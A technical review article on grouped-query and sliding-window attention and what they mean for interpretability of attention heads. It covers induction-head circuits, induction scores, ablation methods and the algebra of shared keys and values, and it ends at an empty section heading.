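# Grouped-query and sliding-window attention: what they do to attention heads and to induction-head analysis

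## Attention heads, induction heads and how heads are ranked

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design from 2017. The characteristic part of a transformer is the attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. A tiny model has a few dozen heads, and a mid-sized one has over a thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these heads compute. One of the field's best-known findings concerns the induction head, a type of head that continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still uses induction heads as a case study three times, for features, circuits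 and learning dynamics.

Most of what researchers know about single heads comes from models with multi-head attention (MHA), in which every head has its own weights and can attend to all the preceding text. In most newer models, several heads share some of those weights (grouped-query attention), and many newer models limit most of their layers to a recent window of tokens (sliding-window attention). How much of the older work applies to these models is an open question. The answer depends on whether the mathematics carries over, whether the same kinds of head appear, and whether the usual tests still measure what they used to.

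### A layer as a sum of heads

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of $d_{model}$ numbers (768 in a small research model, 5,120 in one with 13 billion parameters). Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. The stream carries information between layers without processing it, and a later layer can use only what the original tokens and the earlier layers have put there. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the logits give the probabilities.

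A typical layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the MLP works on each position separately. Only attention moves anything between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Head $h$ has four matrices, and three of them produce a query $q_i = W_Q^h x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K^h x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V^h x_i$, each a short vector of $d_{head}$ numbers (64 or 128 is common). The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

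$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right), \qquad j \le i,$$

where the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, and its fourth matrix, $W_O^h$, maps the average back into the residual stream. With $H$ heads in the layer, the whole attention step is

$$\mathrm{MHA}(x)_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j .$$

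Code usually does the last step by stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals the sum above, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head. The sum is more useful for interpretability because each head is a separate term, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributes, or to delete it and see what happens.

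The formula leaves out word order. Most current models encode it with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as their content. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

### Two circuits in one head

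Queries and keys affect the output only through their product, and the same goes for the value and output matrices. So four matrices reduce to two:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

The score between two positions is then $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ (up to the constant), and the head writes $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. $W_{QK}$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, determines what it writes when it attends there. Both are $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ matrices with a rank of at most $d_{head}$, so if $d_{head}$ is 64 and $d_{model}$ is 768, each matrix can respond to at most a 64-dimensional part of a residual stream vector.

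One consequence is that the separate numbers in a key mean nothing by themselves. Apply any invertible transformation to all the keys of a head, undo it in the queries, and the head computes exactly what it did before. (Rotary embeddings narrow this freedom, since the rotation sits between query and key.)

Elhage and colleagues justify analyzing the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the attention patterns.

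This separation causes errors, which are easiest to see in a one-layer model. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit acts only on "keep" and has no access to the word the head is attending from. Elhage and colleagues found such errors throughout their one-layer models.

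### The induction circuit, step by step

We write the text *red kite over red* as S A B C A, where S is a special start token. The natural guess for the next token is B, *kite*. We number the positions from 0 and write $e_A$ for the vector of token A, and likewise for the other tokens. We ignore everything in the model except two heads in consecutive layers.

The first is a previous-token head. It attends from each position to the one just before, whatever the tokens are, and its OV matrix $M$ maps the previous token's embedding to a vector that is added at the current position. After this layer, position 2 holds $e_B + M e_A$, which is its own token's embedding plus a mark that the previous token was A. Position 3 holds $e_C + M e_B$, and position 4, the second *red*, holds $e_A + M e_C$.

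The second is the induction head. Its score for attending from position 4 to position 2 is $x_4^\top W_{QK}\, x_2$, and multiplying this out gives four terms, of which the important one is

$$e_A^\top \, W_{QK} M \, e_A .$$

This term has the current token on the left and the mark at position 2 on the right. For the other positions, the right side is the start token at position 1, $e_B$ at position 3 and $e_C$ at position 4. If training has made $W_{QK}M$ produce a large result when both sides are the same token and a small one otherwise, position 2 gets the highest score and the softmax gives it most of the weight.

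In the final copying step, the induction head's OV circuit reads the content at position 2, which includes $e_B$, and writes a version of it at position 4. The unembedding turns this into a higher logit for B, so the model predicts *kite*.

Elhage and colleagues call the middle step K-composition, meaning that the output of an earlier head enters the keys of a later one. Q-composition and V-composition are the same thing for queries and values. A single layer can't do K-composition, because the score between two positions would then depend only on the two tokens there, and *kite* alone contains no information about *red* coming before it. The previous-token head spans one position, while the induction head has to span the distance back to the earlier occurrence, which is two positions here and may be thousands in a long document.

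Trained heads come fairly close to this, with some additional composition. To measure composition between two heads, Elhage and colleagues computed the size of the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ relative to the sizes of its factors. Their first figure showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads of a two-layer model, but a bug in their software had filtered out other composition. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head matters as much as before, and two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

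Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, described a more direct check on two-layer models of the same type in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). He replaced a head's real attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, it avoided 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. The textbook circuit therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what an induction head does in a tiny model.

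### Defining a head by what it does, or by how it works

The circuit gives a mechanistic definition of an induction head as a head whose keys depend on the output of a previous-token head and whose OV circuit copies. Applying this definition requires analysing the weights, which becomes very hard once a model has MLPs and many layers, so Olsson and colleagues switched to a behavioural one. They define an induction head as any head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on knowing which words usually follow others.

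The first property is prefix matching: the head attends to the token that should come next if the pattern repeats. The test for this uses 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start token, and averages the attention each head gives to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier repeats. The second property is copying. The test for copying passes a head's output directly through the unembedding and measures how much it raises the logit of the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1.

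Later work often keeps only the first measurement, under the name of induction score. For a random sequence of $P$ tokens followed by one repeat of it, the score is

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} A^h_{i,\;i-P+1} .$$

$P$ is the repetition period, and the head has to attend exactly $P-1$ tokens back. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used $P = 50$ and averaged over 1,000 sequences. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) also measures induction by scores on repeated random tokens, in four models with rotary embeddings and 135 million to 7 billion parameters. In all four, the score correlates negatively (−0.55 to −0.74) with a number computed from a head's weights that reflects how strongly the head depends on rotary position.

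The two definitions mostly agree in small attention-only models, where Olsson and colleagues could check the behavioural scores against the eigenvalues of the weight matrices. They can disagree in several ways. For example, GPT-2 shows signs of a different circuit for the same behaviour. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its *position*. A later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there, which is Q-composition. This works only if the residual stream contains positions, which rotary embeddings alone don't add to it.

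In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but *lower* the logit of the token they attend to. These aren't induction heads by their definition, but an induction score based only on attention would count them. They do count a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that helps with translation between English, French and German, although it copies only weakly. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. They guess that the copying score is low because later layers process the head's output further.

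### What the 2022 evidence covered

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it gets more text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss, measured in nats, is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. Across 34 transformers, they found an abrupt change early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed much of this improvement.

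That evidence is correlational, as is most of the evidence for the larger models. Those models had from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and each had only 14 or 15 snapshots saved during training. Olsson and colleagues say the change might be the point when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, and induction heads might be only one of many results.

For small models they had stronger evidence, of two kinds. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it,

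$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

with $\alpha$ learned separately for each head. This supplies the shifted key without any previous-token head. One-layer models with the change now did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. They also removed heads one at a time, in models of up to six layers. In the attention-only ones almost all of the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. They ran no such removals on the full-scale models, because the cost grows faster than model size. Their own summary table rates the case that induction heads do most of the work as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large ones.

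This work is no longer recent, and its causal evidence comes from very small models. The full-scale models already mixed ordinary heads with local ones, in which a token attends only to a fixed window of recent positions. So windowed attention was present in this literature from the start, even if nobody was studying it.

In the main reply, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They studied twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, all of which use MHA. The two kinds of head barely overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both its induction score and its function-vector score. But the scores correlate, so removing the top induction heads also removes some heads with a function-vector role. When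 Yin and Steinhardt kept those heads in place in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy (learning a task from ten examples in the prompt) no more than removing random heads did. On the 2022 measure, the loss difference between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

The two papers disagree less than it seems because they used one phrase for two different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split. It also finds that the effect of removing induction heads keeps growing with position in the text, while that of removing function-vector heads largely levels off. If that holds generally, induction heads matter most in long contexts.

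Retrieval heads also operate mainly in long contexts, where they bring a needed item from far back in the context to the position where the model is writing its answer. Researchers usually look for retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in a long document, asking the model about it, and checking which heads attend to each hidden token as the model copies it.

### Ranking heads by taking them out

Ranking heads by removing them goes back to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019). *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* studied a translation model and BERT, a text classifier. It multiplied each head's output in the MHA sum by a switch $\xi_h$ and set one switch at a time from 1 to 0. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing four of those eight improved the translations.

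It would be wrong to conclude that heads hardly matter. Removing them cumulatively, least important first, Michel and colleagues could delete about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell noticeably, after which it fell sharply. And cutting the last layer of attention between encoder and decoder down to its single best head cost at least 13.5 points on a quality score of 36. For the cumulative test they ranked heads by a cheaper measure,

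$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| ,$$

the average sensitivity of the loss to a small turn of the switch. One pass forward and one backward through the model gives it for all heads at once. The drawback is that it describes a small turn, and removal is a large one.

Such removals are called ablations, and the results depend on how they are done. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level on a synthetic sequence task, while zeroing as many other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model also did badly but stayed above chance. Later layers never received zeros in that place during training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar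 input. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, though their conclusions also held with zeros. With either method, a comparison with equally many random heads is a sensible control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also uses one, zeroing each chosen head's result just before the output matrix and leaving queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.

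Olsson and colleagues mostly used a third kind, pattern-preserving ablation. They save every attention pattern in a first run, then zero the head in a second run while forcing all the other heads to attend as they did before. This isolates what the head contributes to the content that later heads move, but not what it contributes to *where* they attend. The method is therefore very poorly suited to previous-token heads, whose only role in the induction circuit is to steer a later head's attention. The same head can rank near the bottom under pattern-preserving ablation and near the top under ordinary ablation.

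Redundancy distorts every one-at-a-time ranking, whichever kind of ablation it uses. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on a small image-labelling task and found that all eight heads in the second layer did some induction. Deleting any one of them except the strongest changed almost nothing. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy with the other seven deleted, and those seven together reached about the same accuracy without it. Ranked by deletion, the weaker heads look useless, although several do well on the task alone. The first layer was also redundant, since each of its three previous-token heads could by itself bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

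## Grouped-query attention: what is shared and what stays separate

All of that work treats a head as self-contained, with its own four matrices and its own term in the sum. In grouped-query attention (GQA), each query head still has its own query matrix, output matrix and attention pattern, but it gets its keys and values from a KV head that it shares with several other query heads. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls GQA "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models, so a current open model chosen for study will probably use it.

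### Where the sharing came from

Sharing KV heads was meant to speed up generation. For each new token, a model has to load the whole KV cache from memory but does little arithmetic, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention (MQA), in which all the query heads of a layer use a single KV head. In code, this removes the "heads" dimension from the keys and values but keeps it for the queries. On a translation model with eight heads, MQA cut the time for one decoding step from 47 milliseconds to 3.9.

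MQA lowers quality somewhat and can make training unstable. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several MQA models from scratch. The loss spiked often during training, and the models then diverged when fine-tuned on long inputs. As a compromise, they divided the query heads into groups and gave each group one KV head. They compared the three designs on T5-XXL, a large text-to-text model, using summarisation, translation and question answering tasks. MHA averaged 47.2 points and took 1.51 seconds per sample. The grouped version with eight KV heads averaged 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, and MQA averaged 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds.

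The grouped model started as a finished MHA model. The key matrices within each group were averaged into one, as were the value matrices, and the result was trained for another 5% of the original training steps. It's a little surprising that this works, because averaging two heads' key matrices mixes coordinates that need not correspond. Yet in a test on a smaller T5, averaging beat both keeping a single head and starting from random matrices, and the grouped XXL model performed reasonably even before the extra training.

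Models such as Llama 3 use GQA as part of their basic design, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also cites faster generation and a smaller cache as the reasons. Converting a trained model to GQA could produce different heads than training with GQA from the start, because the converted model's queries were first trained with separate keys. Ainslie and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches because they lacked the computing power.

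### The definition

Let a layer have $H$ query heads and $G$ KV heads, so that the group size is $r = H/G$. Number both kinds of head from 0. Query head $h$ then uses KV head

$$g(h) = \lfloor h/r \rfloor ,$$

which is $h/r$ rounded down, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{GQA}(x)_i = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^{g(h)} x_j, \qquad A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)^\top\, W_K^{g(h)} x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right).$$

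The formula differs from the MHA formula only in the index on the key and value matrices, which is $g(h)$ instead of $h$. It reduces to MHA when $r = 1$, where every query head has its own KV head, and to MQA when $r = H$, where all query heads share one. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) works through the example of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer. Its group size is 7, so heads 0 to 6 use KV head 0, heads 7 to 13 use KV head 1, and so on. Some papers number heads from 1 and round up instead. The groups are the same, but a reader who looks up "head 7" under the wrong convention will put it in the wrong group.

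### What it saves in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads of width 128. The cache for one layer takes up, by the formula that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives for 16-bit numbers,

$$2 \times \text{length} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head width} \times 2 \text{ bytes},$$

where the first 2 is there because a layer stores both keys and values. For one token that is $2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096$ bytes, and over 32 layers it comes to 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The model accepts texts of about 128,000 tokens. Taking that as $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ tokens, the three designs compare as follows.

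| Design | KV heads per layer | Cache per token | Cache for the full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 32 | 512 KiB | 64 GiB |
| GQA, as in the real model | 8 | 128 KiB | 16 GiB |
| MQA | 1 | 16 KiB | 2 GiB |

The model's 8 billion parameters take up about 16 GB at the same precision, so with MHA the cache for a single long document would be about four times the size of the model.

GQA hardly changes the arithmetic of attention. Each of the 32 query heads still compares its queries with every earlier token and produces its own set of weights. Llama-3.1-8B therefore has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ attention patterns, as it would with MHA, but only 256 sets of keys and values. Having fewer key-value pairs to analyse helps researchers who study what tokens store, and *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) counts this as an advantage of grouped models.

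### The two circuits, rewritten

The QK and OV circuits carry over with one change of index:

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^{g(h)}, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, W_V^{g(h)} .$$

Each query head has its own query matrix, so two heads in the same group can attend to different positions. Each also has its own output matrix, so the two heads can write different things even when they attend to the same position. But the group shares its key and value matrices, so all its heads receive information from the residual stream at position $j$ only through the 128-dimensional key $W_K^g x_j$ and the 128-dimensional value $W_V^g x_j$.

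This restriction limits the rank of the matrix formed by stacking the QK matrices of the $r$ heads in a group on top of one another. In MHA the stack can have a rank of up to $r\,d_{head}$ (as long as $d_{model}$ is at least that large). In GQA its rank is at most $d_{head}$, because each row is a combination of the rows of the same $W_K^g$. The same holds for the stacked OV matrices and $W_V^g$. For a whole layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight KV heads, the limit is $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. At least three quarters of the stream's dimensions therefore cannot affect how strongly a token attracts attention from any head in that layer.

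Sharing keys also makes some comparisons between the raw queries of different heads meaningful. In MHA they are not, because each head can have its own arbitrary coordinates. In a group, any change of coordinates in the keys has to be undone in all $r$ queries at once, so the queries share a coordinate system. If two heads in a group have queries $q$ and $q'$ at some position, their scores for token $j$ differ by $(q - q')^\top k_j$ (again up to the constant), so equal queries give equal attention patterns. Angles between queries still have no fixed meaning, because a change of coordinates can stretch as well as rotate.

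### Every grouped layer is a multi-head layer with copies

Take any GQA layer and build an MHA layer from it as follows. Keep all the query and output matrices, and give each query head $h$ its own copy of the matrices it used to share:

$$\tilde W_K^h = W_K^{g(h)}, \qquad \tilde W_V^h = W_V^{g(h)} .$$

Head $h$ of the new layer computes the key $\tilde W_K^h x_j = W_K^{g(h)} x_j$, which is the key it had before, so its scores and attention weights are also the same. It averages the same values with those weights and applies the same output matrix. Each head therefore adds the same term to the sum, and the two layers give the same output for every input. The result also holds with rotary position embeddings, because the rotation depends on a token's position and is the same for all heads.

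*TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) shows that copying the computed keys for each query head, as GQA code usually does, is equivalent to copying the key matrix beforehand. The paper uses this result for a different purpose, but for interpretability it means that everything in the previous section that follows from the MHA formula also holds for GQA. A layer is still a sum of heads, each head still splits into two circuits, and K-composition with a previous-token head still produces induction. Software written for MHA also gives correct results when run on the copied matrices.

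The copy is not independent, because editing $W_K^g$ in the real model changes it for $r$ heads at once. *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on the weights of individual heads, could divide Llama-2-13B's weights directly by head, but in Llama-3.1-8B it had to follow the shared KV heads.

The equality also holds only for a layer whose weights stand still. During training, the shared matrix moves according to the summed demands of its group,

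$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K^g} = \sum_{h\,:\,g(h)=g} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde W_K^h},$$

whereas in the MHA copy each term would move only its own head's matrix, and the copies would soon drift apart. So the proof guarantees that the old mathematics describes a grouped model correctly. It gives no guarantee that training a grouped model produces the same heads.

### Why the reverse fails

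Most MHA layers can't be reproduced by a GQA layer with the same number of query heads and the same head width. The smallest example has two query heads and keys of width 1. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers per token, and the text contains the tokens X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 1) and Z = (0, 0). In MHA, one head can use the first number as its key and the other head the second. The first head can then give X the most attention and Y and Z equal amounts, while the second gives Y the most and X and Z equal amounts.

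Now let the heads share one key, a single number per token. The first head needs Y and Z to have the same key so that it can treat them alike, and the second needs the same for X and Z. All three keys are then equal, so each head gives all three tokens the same score. The same conflict arises at any key width once the heads in a group need more separate dimensions of the source token than one key has. A key $r$ times as wide, with a section for each head's old key, avoids this but makes the cache as big as it was with MHA.

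It is less clear how much models lose through this. Meng and colleagues converted two Qwen2.5 models to multi-head latent attention (MLA), in which the cache holds one compressed vector per token and each head derives its own keys and values from it. The conversion kept the cache the same size but let heads that had shared keys use different ones. After fine-tuning on the same data, the converted models had a lower training loss than the originals and did better, mainly on mathematics and code. But in a control that gave the heads the same freedom and initialized the new matrices more simply, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose only from 81.96% to 82.11%. Letting heads use different keys therefore can't fully explain the improvement, and Meng and colleagues don't explain the rest.

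*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) keeps a shared key and value and adds a small correction for each head. It reports the lowest test loss among the designs it compares, in models from 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters, with a cache roughly half the size of MHA's. This suggests that complete sharing discards something useful and that a small correction is enough to restore it.

### One key, two jobs

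A group is limited by the width of its shared key, but 128 dimensions leave some room for its heads to differ. A small construction shows that two heads with the same keys can do quite different jobs.

Take the text *red kite over red* from the previous section, written S A B C A. After the previous-token head, position $j$ holds its own token plus the mark for the one before, $x_j = e_{t_j} + M e_{t_{j-1}}$. Give each token $t$ a code $u_t$, which is a vector of 64 numbers with length 1, chosen so that the codes of different tokens are nearly perpendicular. Let $E$ be a matrix that turns an embedding $e_t$ into $u_t$ and ignores the marks. Let $P$ be a matrix that turns a mark $M e_t$ into $u_t$ and ignores the embeddings. (Both exist if embeddings and marks occupy separate parts of the residual stream.) The shared key matrix is $E$ on top of $P$, so that each key has two halves:

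$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} E \\ P \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_j = \begin{pmatrix} u_{t_j} \\ u_{t_{j-1}} \end{pmatrix} .$$

| Position | Token | First half of the key | Second half of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | S (no earlier token) |
| 1 | A, *red* | A | S |
| 2 | B, *kite* | B | A |
| 3 | C, *over* | C | B |
| 4 | A, *red* | A | C |

Two query heads use these keys. Both encode the current token, but each puts the code in a different half of its query and leaves the other half at zero:

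$$W_Q^1 = \beta \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ E \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q^2 = \beta \begin{pmatrix} E \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

At position 4, the first head's query matches A in the second half of the key at position 2. The head therefore attends to *kite*, which makes it an induction head. The second head's query matches A in the first half of the keys at positions 1 and 4, so that head detects duplicates. If $\beta$ is set so that a match scores 8 and anything else scores about 0, then after the softmax the induction head gives 99.9% of its attention to position 2, and the duplicate detector gives just under half to each of the two *reds*.

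The two QK circuits, $\beta E^\top P$ and $\beta E^\top E$, share only the key matrix, and only the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. When tracing composition, the large product of the shared $W_K$ with $M$ would by itself suggest that the previous-token head feeds both heads. Only the full product $W_{QK}^h M$, calculated for each query head, distinguishes the head that uses this output from the one that ignores it.

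Heads that divide a shared key between them match tokens less precisely, because each has fewer dimensions and the codes of a large vocabulary can't all be perpendicular in so few. For random codes with $m$ numbers, the overlap between two unrelated tokens is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where a perfect match is 1. This is about 0.09 for a head with all 128 dimensions to itself and 0.125 for a head with 64. If both heads' codes are spread over all 128 dimensions, each code is less noisy, but every query also picks up noise from the other code, and the total is again about 0.125. If $r$ heads split a key evenly, the noise grows by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$. Rotary embeddings further limit the useful dimensions. They rotate some pairs of dimensions quickly with distance and others slowly, and only the slow pairs are much use for recognising a token from far away, so the heads have to divide those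 pairs between them.

Width also matters for unshared heads. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* proves that narrow queries and keys can severely limit what an attention layer can represent, even if it has very many heads. Its example is a task based on nearest-neighbour search that a single full-width head can do at any text length. The proof isn't about sharing, but a head that can use only part of its group's key is in effect a narrower head.

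Query heads can also use the same parts of a key, so one key with a few well-chosen features can serve many different queries. For instance, a third query head could combine the two halves by giving A a positive weight in the second half and a negative weight in the first. This would give induction that avoids repeated copies of the same word.

All of this shows only what is possible. Heads within one layer of a grouped model can differ a great deal. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a long-context retrieval task, only a few heads in a layer contributed much to the answer, while many of their neighbours contributed almost nothing. Whether heads in the same *group* differ that much has to be measured.

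### What sharing values rules out

Sharing values has a sharper consequence than sharing keys. Suppose two heads of a group have the same attention pattern $A$. Their combined contribution at position $i$ is

$$W_O^1 \sum_j A_{ij} v_j + W_O^2 \sum_j A_{ij} v_j = \left(W_O^1 + W_O^2\right) \sum_j A_{ij} v_j ,$$

which is exactly what a single head with the output matrix $W_O^1 + W_O^2$ would contribute. In MHA, two heads with identical patterns can still divide the work, with one moving a word's identity and the other its grammatical role, each in 128 dimensions of its own. In a group, the second head adds nothing that one head couldn't have done. The extra query heads in a group are useful only to the extent that they attend differently.

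Even when the heads attend to different places, the value at each place has to contain everything that any of them needs. An induction head needs the value to hold the token's identity. If the value holds nothing else, the duplicate detector above is useless, because it attends only to copies of the current token and so gets the code for *red* whether or not there is an earlier *red*. To pass on anything informative, it needs the value to include something that differs between the copies, such as the word before each one. That has to fit into the same 128 numbers as the token's identity, so both lose precision.

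Each query head in a group keeps its own output matrix. If two heads have output matrices of opposite sign, one can raise the logit of the token it attends to while the other lowers it. An ordinary induction head can therefore share its keys and values with a head that matches prefixes but suppresses the token it finds. A copying score still belongs to a query head, because calculating one per KV head would combine these opposite effects.

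### More query heads or more KV heads

If the extra query heads are useful because they can attend to different places, giving a model more of them should help even when the keys and values stay the same. Shazeer's 2019 experiments include a test of this. He trained small translation and language models with different arrangements of heads, and adjusted the width of other layers to keep the total number of parameters equal. The results below are perplexities for the language models and log-perplexities for the translation models. Perplexity is derived from the loss, and lower is better for both measures.

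| Query heads | KV heads | Head width | Translation, log perplexity | Language model, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 128 | 1.424 | 29.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 128 | 1.439 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 128 | 1.518 | 31.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 1.513 | 30.9 |

The last three arrangements have caches of the same size. Going from one query head to eight on the same single KV head closes about 84% of the gap to full MHA in translation and about 77% in language modelling. Eight very narrow heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, close much less of it. So in these models, most of MHA's gain over a single head came from having several queries and outputs rather than several sets of keys and values.

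Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, examined the question on newer models, using the Llama 3 architecture with 21 combinations of query and KV heads and up to 1.2 billion parameters. A new query head adds a query and an output matrix, and a new KV head adds a key and a value matrix, so each adds the same number of parameters. Adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads, with diminishing returns for both. In one of their fitted curves for the 1.2-billion-parameter size, going from 8 to 16 heads lowers the loss by about 0.027, and going from 16 to 32 lowers it by another 0.023. They suggest that more query heads let a model capture more patterns of dependence between tokens, while more KV heads let it store more about each token, and that capturing more patterns may matter more. This explanation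 fits the algebra above, but they didn't look inside the models to check it.

Their practical advice for long texts is to use fewer query heads and fewer KV heads, and to use the memory and computation saved for a larger model. A model with 1.8 billion parameters and 8 query heads on a single KV head reached the same loss (2.615) as one with 1.2 billion parameters and Llama 3's arrangement of 32 on 8. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the larger model needed 50.8% less memory and 57.8% less computation. It was also somewhat better at finding a hidden item in a text of 16,000 tokens (46.0% against 30.4%), although both models did very badly at 128,000 (6.7% and 5.2%). One KV head per layer is evidently enough for some retrieval, though the model's larger size may account for its lead. The best arrangement also depends on the target loss. For a loss slightly below that of an 8-billion-parameter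 model with Llama 3's arrangement, their method gives 32 query heads and 32 KV heads, which is plain MHA, at contexts of up to 32,000 tokens.

*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) reports a result that fits less well. It held the total number of query and KV heads fixed and varied the split between them, in models of 80 to 297 million parameters. The loss went up and down with no steady trend, though it should have fallen as query heads replaced KV heads if a query head always lowered the loss more than a KV head. These models are small, and replacing KV heads with query heads differs from only adding query heads, because each remaining KV head must also serve more queries. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the advantage of query heads as a law.

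### How far sharing goes in 2026

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on an open model for consumer hardware, describes 52 layers with 32 query heads and 2 KV heads each, so 16 query heads share each KV head's keys and values. Llama 3 used 8 KV heads at every size, so its largest version, with 128 query heads, also had groups of 16, but it had eight sets of keys and values per layer instead of two. Each head in Muse Glimmer is 128 dimensions wide, so all the attention scores in a layer depend on at most 256 key dimensions per source token, compared with 6,656 dimensions in the residual stream.

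Memory explains the choice, because the model has to fit into 32 GB. If every layer kept the whole context, its cache would take 52 KiB per token, less than half of what the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B needs, and it takes even less in practice because most layers keep only a recent window. Meta also tried two versions of a simplified MLA in the layers that see the whole context, and both did worse than GQA on long-context tests. This is some evidence against the advantage that Meng and colleagues found, although the designs differ. Raschka accepts that MLA can give better quality for the same cache size, but thinks GQA has survived because it is easier to implement and train.

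In a group of 16, the even split from the construction above would leave each head 8 dimensions of the key. A perfect match would score 1 against a background of about 0.35, which is far too noisy to pick one exact word out of a long text. If such a group contains a good induction head, that head must be using many more than 8 dimensions, and the other 15 heads must use the same features or share the remaining dimensions.

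## Do query heads that share keys and values do the same job?

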